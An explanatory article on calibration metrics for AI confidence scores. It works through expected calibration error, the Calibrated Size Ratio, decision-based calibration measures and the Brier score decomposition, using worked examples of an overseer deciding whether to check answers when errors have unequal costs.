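# Which calibration metrics matter when AI errors have unequal costs

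## What is a calibrated confidence, and why do unequal error costs change how it should be judged?

A confidence is the probability that an answer is right, either stated by the system that gave the answer or derived from its output. Language models, image classifiers and medical risk scores can all supply one. The overseer, meaning the person or program that receives the answer, can use the confidence to decide whether to rely on the answer or look at it again. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasters, who have long had to give probabilities that people can act on. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost, for example, helps a farmer only if that number is reliable.

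For the number to mean something, it has to agree with how often the answers turn out right. That agreement is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Written out, a system is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p,

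where the bar means "given that". Meteorologists call the same property reliability.

Calibration describes groups of answers. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence is no evidence of miscalibration, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. But if 200 out of a thousand such answers are wrong, that is strong evidence of miscalibration.

Calibration is also different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. An overseer can't use those confidences to sort the answers, though, because they are all the same. A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same pictures. The larger network was right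 more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

### Overconfidence and the reliability diagram

A system is overconfident when it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident when it is right more often. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to checking seasonal forecasts, gives a typical example of overconfidence, in which forecasts give an unusually warm season a 65% chance but one occurs only about 55% of the time.

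The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups past answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Suppose a system has given 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence:

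| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Position on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 195 | 65% | above the diagonal |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 80% | on it |
| 95% | 300 | 264 | 88% | below it |

This system is underconfident at low confidence levels and overconfident at high ones. Its average confidence is 78.5% and its overall accuracy is 77.9%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated if you compare only those two figures. But 12% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are wrong, whereas a calibrated system would get 5% of them wrong.

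Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers fall in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal could represent a few answers or millions. The Met Office adds a second chart that shows how often the forecasts used each probability. Machine learning researchers more often summarize the diagram with a single number, the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Many developers publish neither the diagram nor this number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

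### The overseer's two errors

So far, none of this depends on what the confidence is used for. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) describes a system in which an AI proposes a score for every student's answer to every question, and a filter either accepts the score or sends the work to a human grader. Nobody knows the correct score at that point. A stricter filter sends more work to human graders but accepts fewer wrong scores.

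An overseer in this position can waste a check on a correct answer, or accept a wrong answer and let the error take effect. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studies the same arrangement for typed decision models, which take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each. Brom describes accepting a wrong answer as a wrong action executed without anyone seeing it, and says that which error is worse "is not a statistical question". It depends on what the system does with the answer, and someone accountable has to decide.

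Once somebody has, the rest is arithmetic. Let C be the cost of a check and L the loss when a wrong answer gets through, with C smaller than L. Assume for now that a check always finds and repairs the error. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 0 | L |
| Overseer checks | C | C |

Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, which for a calibrated system is one minus the confidence. Accepting costs nothing with probability 1 − p and L with probability p, so on average it costs pL. Checking costs C whatever the truth is. Checking is therefore cheaper when pL > C, which is to say when

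p > C/L.

That ratio is the decision threshold. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) derives it the same way for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where C might be the price of evacuating a city and L the damage if a hurricane hits it without an evacuation. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the probability of the event exceeds 0.1. Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that the user must put a number on the loss, even though it may include human suffering.

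If checking an answer costs C = 1 and accepting a wrong one costs L = 50, the threshold for checking is a 1/50, or 2%, chance of error. An answer with a 3% chance of being wrong costs 1.5 on average to accept and 1 to check, so the overseer should check it even though it is 97% likely to be right. This kind of caution is ordinary practice in other fields. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

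### The same threshold in its general form

Machine learning usually writes the threshold differently. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, consider a choice between acting and holding back, where c_FP is the cost of acting when there was no need (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of holding back when action was needed (a false negative). The expected costs are (1 − p)c_FP for acting and p·c_FN for holding back. They are equal at

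p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In one example, supporting a student unnecessarily costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, so the school should step in when a student's chance of dropping out exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9%.

This looks like a different rule from C/L, and putting L in place of c_FN would indeed give a different answer. The formula counts only the *extra* cost of choosing wrongly. If the answer is right, the best move is to accept, at a cost of 0, so a needless check costs C more than it had to. If the answer is wrong, the best move is to check, and that costs C as well. Missing the error therefore costs L − C more than the best the overseer could have done. Put those in and the two forms agree:

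C / (C + (L − C)) = C/L.

With the numbers above, 1/(1 + 49) = 2%.

Elkan found a version of this mistake in a well-known dataset of German bank loans. Its cost table assigns a cost of 0 to turning away a bad customer and 1 to turning away a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The 1 is a missed profit, measured from a different baseline than the other entries. For an overseer with L = 50, the mistake barely changes the threshold (1/51 instead of 1/50), but with L = 2 it moves the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. As long as the costs share a baseline, the 1 and the 50 could be in minutes or dollars, because Elkan shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every decision unchanged.

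### Where calibration enters

The derivation used the true probability of error, but the overseer has only the stated one. Brom proves that if the system is calibrated, the rule "accept when confidence exceeds 1 − C/L" gives the lowest expected cost of any rule based on confidence alone. Brom also tests the rule when the system is not calibrated, using models that include the multilingual version of Laya, an open-weight typed decision model. When a wrong action cost as much as ten reviews, applying the rule to Laya's raw confidences cost 0.99 reviews per decision, barely less than the cost of 1 for sending everything to a person. Temperature scaling, a one-number correction that sharpens or softens all the confidences together, reduced the cost to 0.79. When a wrong action cost as much as a hundred reviews, the raw confidences cost 3.04 per decision, about three times as much as reviewing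 everything, and the corrected ones still cost more than reviewing everything, at 1.28.

With enough labelled answers, the overseer can ignore what the confidences claim and look for the cut-off that would have cost least in the past. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this for another set of answers, counting a wrong accepted answer as a cost of 1 and a human review as various fractions of that. Accepting every answer would have cost 0.306 per item. Recalibrating the confidences before choosing a single cut-off saved at most 0.028 per item over a single cut-off on the published confidences, a modest gain. The method becomes less reliable when errors are very costly, because the best cut-off then lies among the highest confidences, where there are few mistakes to learn from. In Brom's test at 100 to 1, using a version of Laya with further training on the task,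 a cut-off fitted to past answers cost 0.90 per decision on new ones, compared with 0.59 for the plain formula.

An older response to expensive misses is to adjust the forecast itself. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site kept by a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is costly, and gives fog at airports as the example. This makes sense for a forecaster who can only say "fog" or "no fog". When the forecast is a probability, a cleaner approach is the one Brom argues for, which is estimating the probability without adjusting it for costs, then using the costs to set the threshold. A probability exaggerated to suit one user's costs misleads every user whose costs differ.

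### Two systems with the same confidences

Two invented systems, A and B, each give 10,000 answers. Both state 99% confidence for 2,000 answers and 80% for the other 8,000. A check costs 1 and always fixes an error, while an error let through costs 50. The threshold for checking is therefore a 2% chance of error, so only answers above 98% confidence should go unchecked. The overseer trusts the stated confidences, accepts the 2,000 answers at 99% and checks the rest.

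| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the answers at 99% | 95% (100 wrong) | 99% (20 wrong) |
| Right among the answers at 80% | 80% (1,600 wrong) | 70% (2,400 wrong) |
| Right overall | 83% | 75.8% |
| Cost of 8,000 checks | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of errors let through | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
| Total cost | 13,000 | 9,000 |

If the overseer ignored the confidences and checked all 10,000 answers, the cost would be 10,000. Compared with that, using System B's confidences saves 1,000, while using System A's adds 3,000, even though A's accuracy is seven percentage points higher.

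All the damage comes from the 2,000 accepted answers in System A. They are wrong 5% of the time, so accepting one costs 2.5 on average, while checking it would have cost 1. System B has a larger calibration gap, ten points at the 80% level compared with A's four points at 99%, but the gap does no harm here. The overseer checks those answers whether they are wrong 20% or 30% of the time, because both rates are far above the 2% threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that, for one known threshold, it is enough for cases to fall on the correct side, and miscalibration elsewhere does not change the decision. An overseer whose costs vary needs calibration over the whole range in which the threshold might fall.

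If L = 2, the two errors are equally bad, because a needless check costs 1 and a missed error costs 2 − 1 = 1. The threshold rises to 50%, and the overseer accepts everything from both systems. System A then costs 1,700 × 2 = 3,400 and System B costs 2,420 × 2 = 4,840, so the more accurate system is better. Flores and colleagues note that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally costly. It therefore ranks A and B correctly for this overseer, but wrongly for one who loses 50 on every missed error.

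The example depends on several assumptions, the most important being that checks catch every error. System B sends 2,400 wrong answers to be checked and System A sends only 1,600, so imperfect checking would raise B's cost more. If checks missed one error in ten, each system would cost 21,000. If they missed more than that, A would cost less than B.

The costs in the example are also known and fixed. The figure of 50 doesn't need to be exact, since B is the better choice for any loss between 5 and 100. But real losses can differ from case to case. Elkan's bank, for example, loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves. The example also has only one kind of error, whereas a real system might make harmless and disastrous errors at the same confidence.

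Setting the threshold at C/L also assumes that the overseer cares only about the average cost. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that someone who mainly fears a ruinous total should act on weaker evidence. Its example is a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when 8% of the harmless days bring a false alarm, but the cost of an unusually bad month is lowest when 23% do. An overseer with the same fear would set the threshold below C/L and check more.

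Even if every assumption holds, the overseer can't use the threshold to tell the two systems apart, because both state exactly the same confidences on new answers. The difference shows only in past answers whose outcomes are known, and the overseer has to choose a metric to compare them. Choosing by overall accuracy would have favored System A, so the remaining question is which metrics would have revealed the problem with it.

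## What does expected calibration error measure, hide and guarantee?

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins of a reliability diagram, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

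Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense credit the binned version of ECE to Naeini and colleagues (2015) and to Guo and colleagues. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, trace the same average to Foster and Vohra's 1998 study of forecasts of long sequences of events. A low ECE doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the events. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about them can still drive ECE towards zero by choosing forecasts partly at random, even if an opponent picks the events to keep ECE high.

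Maximum calibration error uses the same bins but reports only the largest gap. Systems A and B each state just two confidences, so each confidence can be its own bin:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at 99% (2,000 answers) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gap at 80% (8,000 answers) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.04 | 0.10 |
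| Cost when a missed error costs 50 checks | 13,000 | 9,000 |

Both measures rank A first, and A is ten times better on ECE, yet it costs this overseer 4,000 more. A's score would not raise suspicion in practice. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) measured ECE for classifiers on fifteen real datasets, and ECE was above 0.008 on twelve of them.

The problem is that ECE weights each gap by the number of answers in its bin, regardless of what the overseer does with them. B's gap covers four times as many answers as A's, but the overseer checks all the answers in B's gap.

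ECE also ignores whether the gap comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. For the overseer with a 2% threshold, underconfidence wastes at most one check per answer, at a cost of 1. Overconfidence can lead the overseer to accept an answer that is certain to be wrong, which costs 49 more than checking it.

Taking the maximum removes the weighting by number of answers without replacing it with anything useful. The maximum can also depend on very little data, since a bin holding a single wrong answer at 95% confidence has an error of 0.95. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither expected nor maximum calibration error consistently ranks systems by expected cost, whatever we assume about the costs of the two errors.

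### A perfect score for uninformative confidences

The easiest way to get a perfect ECE is to give every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. If System B's developer replaced both of its confidences with 75.8%, ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0. The overseer would then see a 24.2% chance of error on every answer and check all 10,000 answers, which would raise the cost from 9,000 to 10,000.

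A developer could do this by accident, because any adjustment that pulls confidences towards the average accuracy can improve ECE while removing the differences an overseer needs. A low ECE therefore means little without a measure of how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Trouble with the bins

Real systems often produce thousands of different confidences, so the analyst has to group them into bins, and the choice of bins can determine the ECE. Suppose a system gives 2,000 answers at 99% confidence, of which 95% are right, and another 2,000 at 94%, of which 98% are right. With fifteen equal bins, a common choice, both groups fall in the top bin. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 96.5%, so ECE is 0. With twenty equal bins, the groups fall in different bins and ECE is 0.04.

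Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence in one part of a merged bin cancels underconfidence in another. The 1,000-answer system in the previous section, which was underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 95%, has an ECE of 0.036 with three bins and 0.006 with one.

Narrow bins, by contrast, tend to inflate ECE. In a small bin the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, deviations in either direction increase it. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, the number of right answers will typically miss 80 by about three, so the measured gap will average about 0.03 when the true gap is 0. With 10,000 answers it would still average about 0.003. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins, which makes published values hard to compare.

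Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that no better estimator will fix this for systems with continuous confidences. They prove that any method that uses n examples to guarantee a low ECE on every possible kind of data must nearly always output one of at most about n² values. A smooth curve of confidences can't have this guarantee, because the true accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring confidences without a finite sample ever revealing it. The result doesn't rule out measuring ECE for a system that states only a few round percentages, as A and B do, because each percentage can have its own bin.

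ECE also usually covers only the top answer. A classifier might give a patient a 60% chance of a cold, 30% of flu and 10% of pneumonia. The usual ECE tests only the 60%, but the doctor may well be deciding whether to order an X-ray because of the 10%. *What is Your Metric Telling You?* (2022) compared several versions of ECE on common neural networks and found that versions based on the top answer missed miscalibration that mattered for other uses. It also found that many standard corrections improved some versions but not others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise a similar worry about AI agents, which can take harmful actions to which they assign a very low probability.

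### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that the basic fault lies in treating equal gaps as equally serious. A gap of five points at 55% confidence means that the system is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%. The same gap at 95% means that it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, twice as often as stated. They propose dividing by the stated chance of error. Their Calibrated Size Ratio, or CSR, is

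CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − confidence),

where the sum includes only the wrong answers. An error at 80% confidence adds 5 to the sum, an error at 99% adds 100, and one at 99.9% adds 1,000.

Each group of answers with the same confidence contributes to the CSR its share of all answers times its actual error rate divided by its stated error rate. A calibrated system therefore has a CSR of 1. System A's answers at 99% are wrong five times as often as stated, so its CSR is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. System B's answers at 80% are wrong 1.5 times as often as stated, so its CSR is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4, and this time B has the better score.

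Martin-Maroto and colleagues read the ratio as a sample size: a calibrated system would need 18,000 answers, 1.8 times as many as A gave, to produce A's errors by chance. The ratio can also be read as a loss. An overseer who trusts a confidence will accept the answer as long as L, counted in checks, is below 1/(1 − confidence), which is 100 for an answer at 99%. CSR is therefore the average loss if the overseer accepted every answer at the highest L its confidence could justify. This loss is one check for a calibrated system and 1.8 checks for A.

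The paper's main theorem is that a system can have an ECE below 1/N and a CSR as large as you like. The construction sets aside one wrong answer from a set of N and gives each of the other answers a confidence equal to the accuracy of its bin, so that they contribute no gap. It then gives the wrong answer it set aside a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. This adds less than 1/N to ECE but 1/(Nδ) to CSR, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. With 10,000 answers and one error at 99.999999% confidence, ECE would be below 0.0001 and CSR at least 10,000.

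The proof correctly shows that the ratio grows without limit, but an overseer who loses 50 on a missed error still loses 50 on this one, whether the confidence was 99% or 99.999999%. The higher confidence does more harm only if someone relies on it for a decision with far more at stake.

#### How the ratio performed in tests

The researchers tested CSR on simulated confidences with ten different distributions and eight relationships between confidence and accuracy, running each combination 100 times. Chance alone can move CSR away from 1, so they measured how far it rose above 1 in standard deviations, calculated under perfect calibration. When accuracy was half the stated confidence, CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 in at least 99% of runs for every distribution. It was less sensitive to milder overconfidence. In the hardest case, where the confidences clustered near 0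 and 1, only 30% of runs exceeded three standard deviations.

The standard deviation is about 0.05 for A and B, so both systems are overconfident beyond reasonable doubt. The researchers also convert the excess into a "risk probability", which is the chance that a calibrated system would have scored lower. The name is easily misread as the chance that the system being tested is overconfident.

The experiments on the fifteen real datasets used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and compared its raw confidences with those produced by two standard corrections. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps raw scores to probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase, where the height of each step is the accuracy observed for the scores in that step.

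| Confidences | Datasets with CSR more than 1 standard deviation too high | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

On a dataset about adult incomes, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.030 to 0.012 but raised CSR from 0.95 to about 33,000. If the top step of the staircase contains no errors in the data used to fit it, isotonic regression assigns that step a confidence of exactly 1, so later predictions on that step are presented as certain even when they are wrong.

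The direction of this result is believable, but its size isn't informative because it depends on where the researchers capped confidence. CSR divides by zero at a confidence of 1, so they set the cap at 1 − 10⁻⁸, and each error at the cap added 100 million to the sum. The ratio reached 2.6 million on breast cancer data, but a cap of 1 − 10⁻⁶ would have given about 26,000 for the same errors.

The same sensitivity makes CSR noisy where an overseer most needs it. In one simulation with 10,000 calibrated answers, many with confidences near 1, the standard deviation of CSR averaged about 16, so a value of 10 would have been unremarkable. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out. If all 8,000 of System A's answers at 80% had been right, and the 100 errors among its answers at 99% had remained, its CSR would have been exactly 1.

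### The guarantee behind ECE

ECE does have a serious defence, which is that it limits how much an overseer can lose by trusting the confidences. Take a group of answers with the same confidence. Let s be the stated chance of error and q the true one. If s and q are on the same side of the threshold C/L, the overseer makes the right choice and loses nothing by the miscalibration. If they are on opposite sides, the overseer makes the wrong choice, at an extra cost of

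|qL − C| = L × |q − C/L|

per answer. Since C/L lies between s and q, its distance from q can't be greater than the gap between s and q. The extra cost is therefore at most L times the gap, and averaging over all the groups gives

avoidable loss per answer ≤ L × ECE.

Rossellini and colleagues prove this for any choice between two actions, on a scale where the two error costs add up to 1. The overseer's costs add up to 1 + 49 = 50.

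For System A the limit is 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 per answer. The actual avoidable loss is 0.3 per answer, which is the extra loss of 3,000 from trusting A divided by 10,000 answers. The limit approaches the actual loss as the stake rises towards 100, where both are 0.8. Above 100, the overseer stops accepting even the answers at 99%, and the avoidable loss drops to 0.

For System B the limit is 50 × 0.08 = 4 per answer, and the actual avoidable loss is 0. That limit is no help to an overseer whose total cost is only 0.9 per answer. Hu and Wu give a similar example with umbrellas. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. ECE is 0.2, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choices with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

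The limit is proportional to L, so the same ECE gives a weaker guarantee as the stakes rise. An overseer can always check every answer at a cost of C each, so the guarantee is useful only if L × ECE is well below C, that is, if ECE is well below C/L. When L is 50 times C, ECE must be well below 0.02, and when L is 1,000 times C, it must be well below 0.001. Even a perfectly calibrated system tested on 10,000 answers at 80% confidence would typically miss the 0.001 target by chance alone.

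The guarantee also requires a separate gap for every confidence the system can state, so it fails for binned ECE. The system with 2,000 answers at 99% and 2,000 at 94% had an ECE of 0 with fifteen bins. If the guarantee held, there would be no avoidable loss, but an overseer with a stake of 50 would lose 0.75 per answer by trusting the system. For continuous confidences, nobody can reliably estimate the version of ECE that carries the guarantee.

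### Calibration errors built on decisions

If the purpose is to limit losses, one could measure them directly. Hu and Wu start with a single decision problem and calculate how much better the user would have done if each stated probability had been replaced by the frequency observed for it. For the overseer with a stake of 50, this improvement is 0.3 per answer for A and 0 for B.

A developer may not know who will use the forecasts, so they then take the largest such improvement over every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. They call this the calibration decision loss, or CDL, and prove that

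ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The factor of 2 appears because, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, each of the two errors can reduce the payoff by as much as 1. CDL also extends to more than two outcomes, and a computer can calculate it efficiently when the list of stated probabilities is finite.

CDL can be much smaller than ECE because a user with one threshold loses only when the forecast and the actual frequency fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, 100 at each whole percentage, and the event happens ten points more often than stated wherever that is possible. ECE is close to 0.1. A user who gains 1 for each correct yes-or-no decision and acts above 50% decides wrongly only on forecasts from 41% to 50%, and loses about 0.01 on average across all forecasts. A user with a different threshold decides wrongly on a different small set of forecasts.

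U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a lower standard. It measures how much worse a user does by following the forecasts than by ignoring them and always acting on the overall frequency, and takes the largest such shortfall over all decision problems. The overseer with a stake of 50 would check every answer if she ignored the confidences. Compared with checking everything, following A's confidences increases her loss by 0.3 per answer, and following B's reduces it by 0.1.

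Forecasts can have a U-calibration error of 0 without being calibrated. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 25% before events that never happen and 75% before events that always do. Each forecast is off by 25 percentage points, but no user would do better by ignoring them.

#### Rewards for hedging

A measure that developers use to select systems should also reward honest forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that U-calibration can fail to do this. In one example, half the events have a 20% chance, the other half have an 80% chance, and the forecaster knows which is which. An honest forecaster usually gets a small penalty because the observed frequencies differ slightly from 20% and 80% by luck. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead almost never gets a penalty, because only extreme luck would let any user do better by ignoring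 the forecasts.

The hedged forecasts are still worse for some users. Someone with a 30% threshold for acting could have used the honest forecasts to tell the two kinds of event apart, but would act every time on the hedged ones. An overseer of high-stakes decisions would have the same problem if a system reported 97% for answers it believed were 99.5% likely to be right.

Qiao and Zhao prove that no calibration measure can simultaneously limit every user's losses, give a small penalty to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coin flips, and always make honest forecasting close to the best strategy. These goals conflict because decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so an arbitrarily small change in a forecast can reverse what a user does.

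Their proof depends on a contrived sequence of events, and the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. For that case they propose step calibration, which adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts for all forecasts at or below a cut-off, and uses the total at the cut-off where it is furthest from zero. Honest forecasting is nearly optimal when this measure is computed on random subsets of the events, and the measure still limits every user's losses.

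#### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues arrived at almost the same measure by starting from the problem of estimation. For every possible interval of confidence, they add up the differences between outcomes and confidences and divide by the total number of answers. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest result. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within an interval, but the intervals where they don't cancel are also included. For the 1,000-answer system, the cutoff calibration error is 0.021, which comes from the answers at 95% alone, compared with an ECE of 0.036.

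Like ECE, the measure limits how much a user can lose relative to other decision rules, but its guarantee has a factor of 2 and is weaker because it compares the user only with the best rule that never becomes less cautious as the forecast rises. ECE's guarantee allows comparison with any rule, including unreasonable ones such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Excluding such rules makes little practical difference.

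In return, a sample gives a reliable estimate however many different confidences the system produces. But the proven margin of error for 10,000 answers at 95% certainty is about 0.22, many times A's value of 0.008. The actual error in the estimate should usually be much smaller, since the proof covers the worst possible data.

A third measure, distance from calibration, is also easy to estimate but gives no such protection. It measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. If an event happens 75% of the time, a forecaster who always says 75% is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the forecast changes to 75.1% whenever the event won't happen and 74.9% whenever it will. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, but a user with a threshold of 75% makes the wrong decision every time. ECE reflects this loss by jumping from 0 to about 0.38, although such a sudden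 jump can look like a defect.

Rossellini and colleagues also reach a different conclusion from Martin-Maroto and colleagues about the two standard corrections, isotonic regression and Platt scaling. They prove that isotonic regression brings cutoff calibration error towards zero as data accumulate, and give an example where Platt scaling leaves the confidences miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Both conclusions can be right, because a few errors in answers given 100% confidence hardly affect a measure that counts answers but dominate one that divides by the stated chance of error. Isotonic regression may be the better choice for an overseer with moderate stakes, provided that nobody takes a confidence of 100% literally.

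#### Whose losses count

The decision-based measures give the following results for Systems A and B. The U-calibration row covers only decisions to accept or check, with losses expressed as a share of L.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| U-calibration error | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| Largest avoidable loss at any stake, in checks per answer | 0.8 (L near 100) | 0.4 (L near 5) |
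| Avoidable loss at a stake of 50, in checks per answer | 0.3 | 0 |

The measures in the first three rows rank A ahead of B, as ECE does, even though two of them were designed around decisions. Those two are based on the worst case across all possible users. For B, that is an overseer with a stake of about 5, who accepts answers with 80% confidence even though 30% of them are wrong. That overseer's losses are irrelevant to one with a stake of 50.

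Whether A or B has the larger worst loss also depends on the scale. To compare users with different stakes, these measures divide each user's loss by that user's stake. A's worst loss of 0.8 checks becomes 0.008 after division by 100, and B's worst loss of 0.4 becomes 0.08 after division by 5, so B's is larger. If a check costs every overseer the same and only the damage from errors varies, it makes more sense to measure loss in checks, which makes A's larger. The Calibrated Size Ratio uses this scale. Its excess over 1 is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the same as the largest avoidable losses in the table.

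An overseer who knows the costs doesn't need to rely on the worst case and can calculate the last row from past answers. But that figure covers only the loss due to miscalibration. The version of System B that gives every answer 75.8% confidence has an avoidable loss of 0 and a perfect score on every other measure in this section, but costs the overseer 1,000 more than the original.

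## What do weather forecasters measure besides calibration?

Meteorologists also measure how well forecasts separate the occasions when an event happens from those when it doesn't, because a system can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. The Brier score, one of their oldest measures, covers both calibration and this separation. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

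### From rain forecasts to the joint distribution

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score. Under older scoring schemes, forecasters who knew the rules could sometimes do better by forecasting something other than what they expected. Under the Brier score, the best strategy is to state the probability they actually believe. Brier gives an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095 on today's scale, where lower is better (the original formula gives twice that), while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

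Brier also tabulated 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier warned that even a good match between forecasts and frequencies would not by itself show that forecasts are useful. It also matters how often the forecasters use each probability, because the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1.

Allan Murphy turned this warning into arithmetic in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the Brier score into three terms called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, then argued for studying the whole joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, meaning how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome. For Systems A and B, the joint distribution is a small table:

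| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A at 99% | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| System A at 80% | 6,400 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| System B at 99% | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 |
| System B at 80% | 5,600 | 2,400 | 8,000 |

Each row of the table shows how often answers with a given confidence are right, which calibration and resolution depend on. Each column shows the confidence levels a system gave to either its right or its wrong answers, which meteorologists call discrimination.

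### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. The first set, p, contains the forecasts as issued. The second, q, replaces each forecast with the frequency observed for it, so all of System A's 99% confidences become 95%. The third, r, gives the base rate every time. If B stands for the Brier score, then

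B(p) = [B(p) − B(q)] − [B(r) − B(q)] + B(r).

This is true because the added terms cancel. The first bracket, called reliability, is the improvement available from recalibration. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. The second bracket, called resolution, is how far the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate. The last term is the uncertainty.

For the Brier score, each part also has a simple formula. Suppose a group of n answers has stated confidence p, and a share q of them are right. Their mean squared error is

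q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Recalibration removes the first part and leaves q(1 − q). Giving the base rate r instead produces (r − q)² + q(1 − q). Subtracting, and averaging over all N answers, gives

reliability = Σ (n/N)(p − q)²,
resolution = Σ (n/N)(q − r)²,
uncertainty = r(1 − r).

System A has a base rate of 83% and System B one of 75.8%, which are simply their accuracies.

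| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the stated confidences | 0.1378 | 0.1780 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.1375 | 0.1700 |
| Brier score of the base rate (uncertainty) | 0.1411 | 0.1834 |
| Reliability | 0.0003 | 0.0080 |
| Resolution | 0.0036 | 0.0135 |

A's Brier score is 0.0003 − 0.0036 + 0.1411 = 0.1378, and B's is 0.0080 − 0.0135 + 0.1834 = 0.1780, apart from rounding. B is much worse calibrated than A but has nearly four times the resolution. B's answers at 99% confidence are right 23 percentage points more often than its answers overall, compared with 12 points for A.

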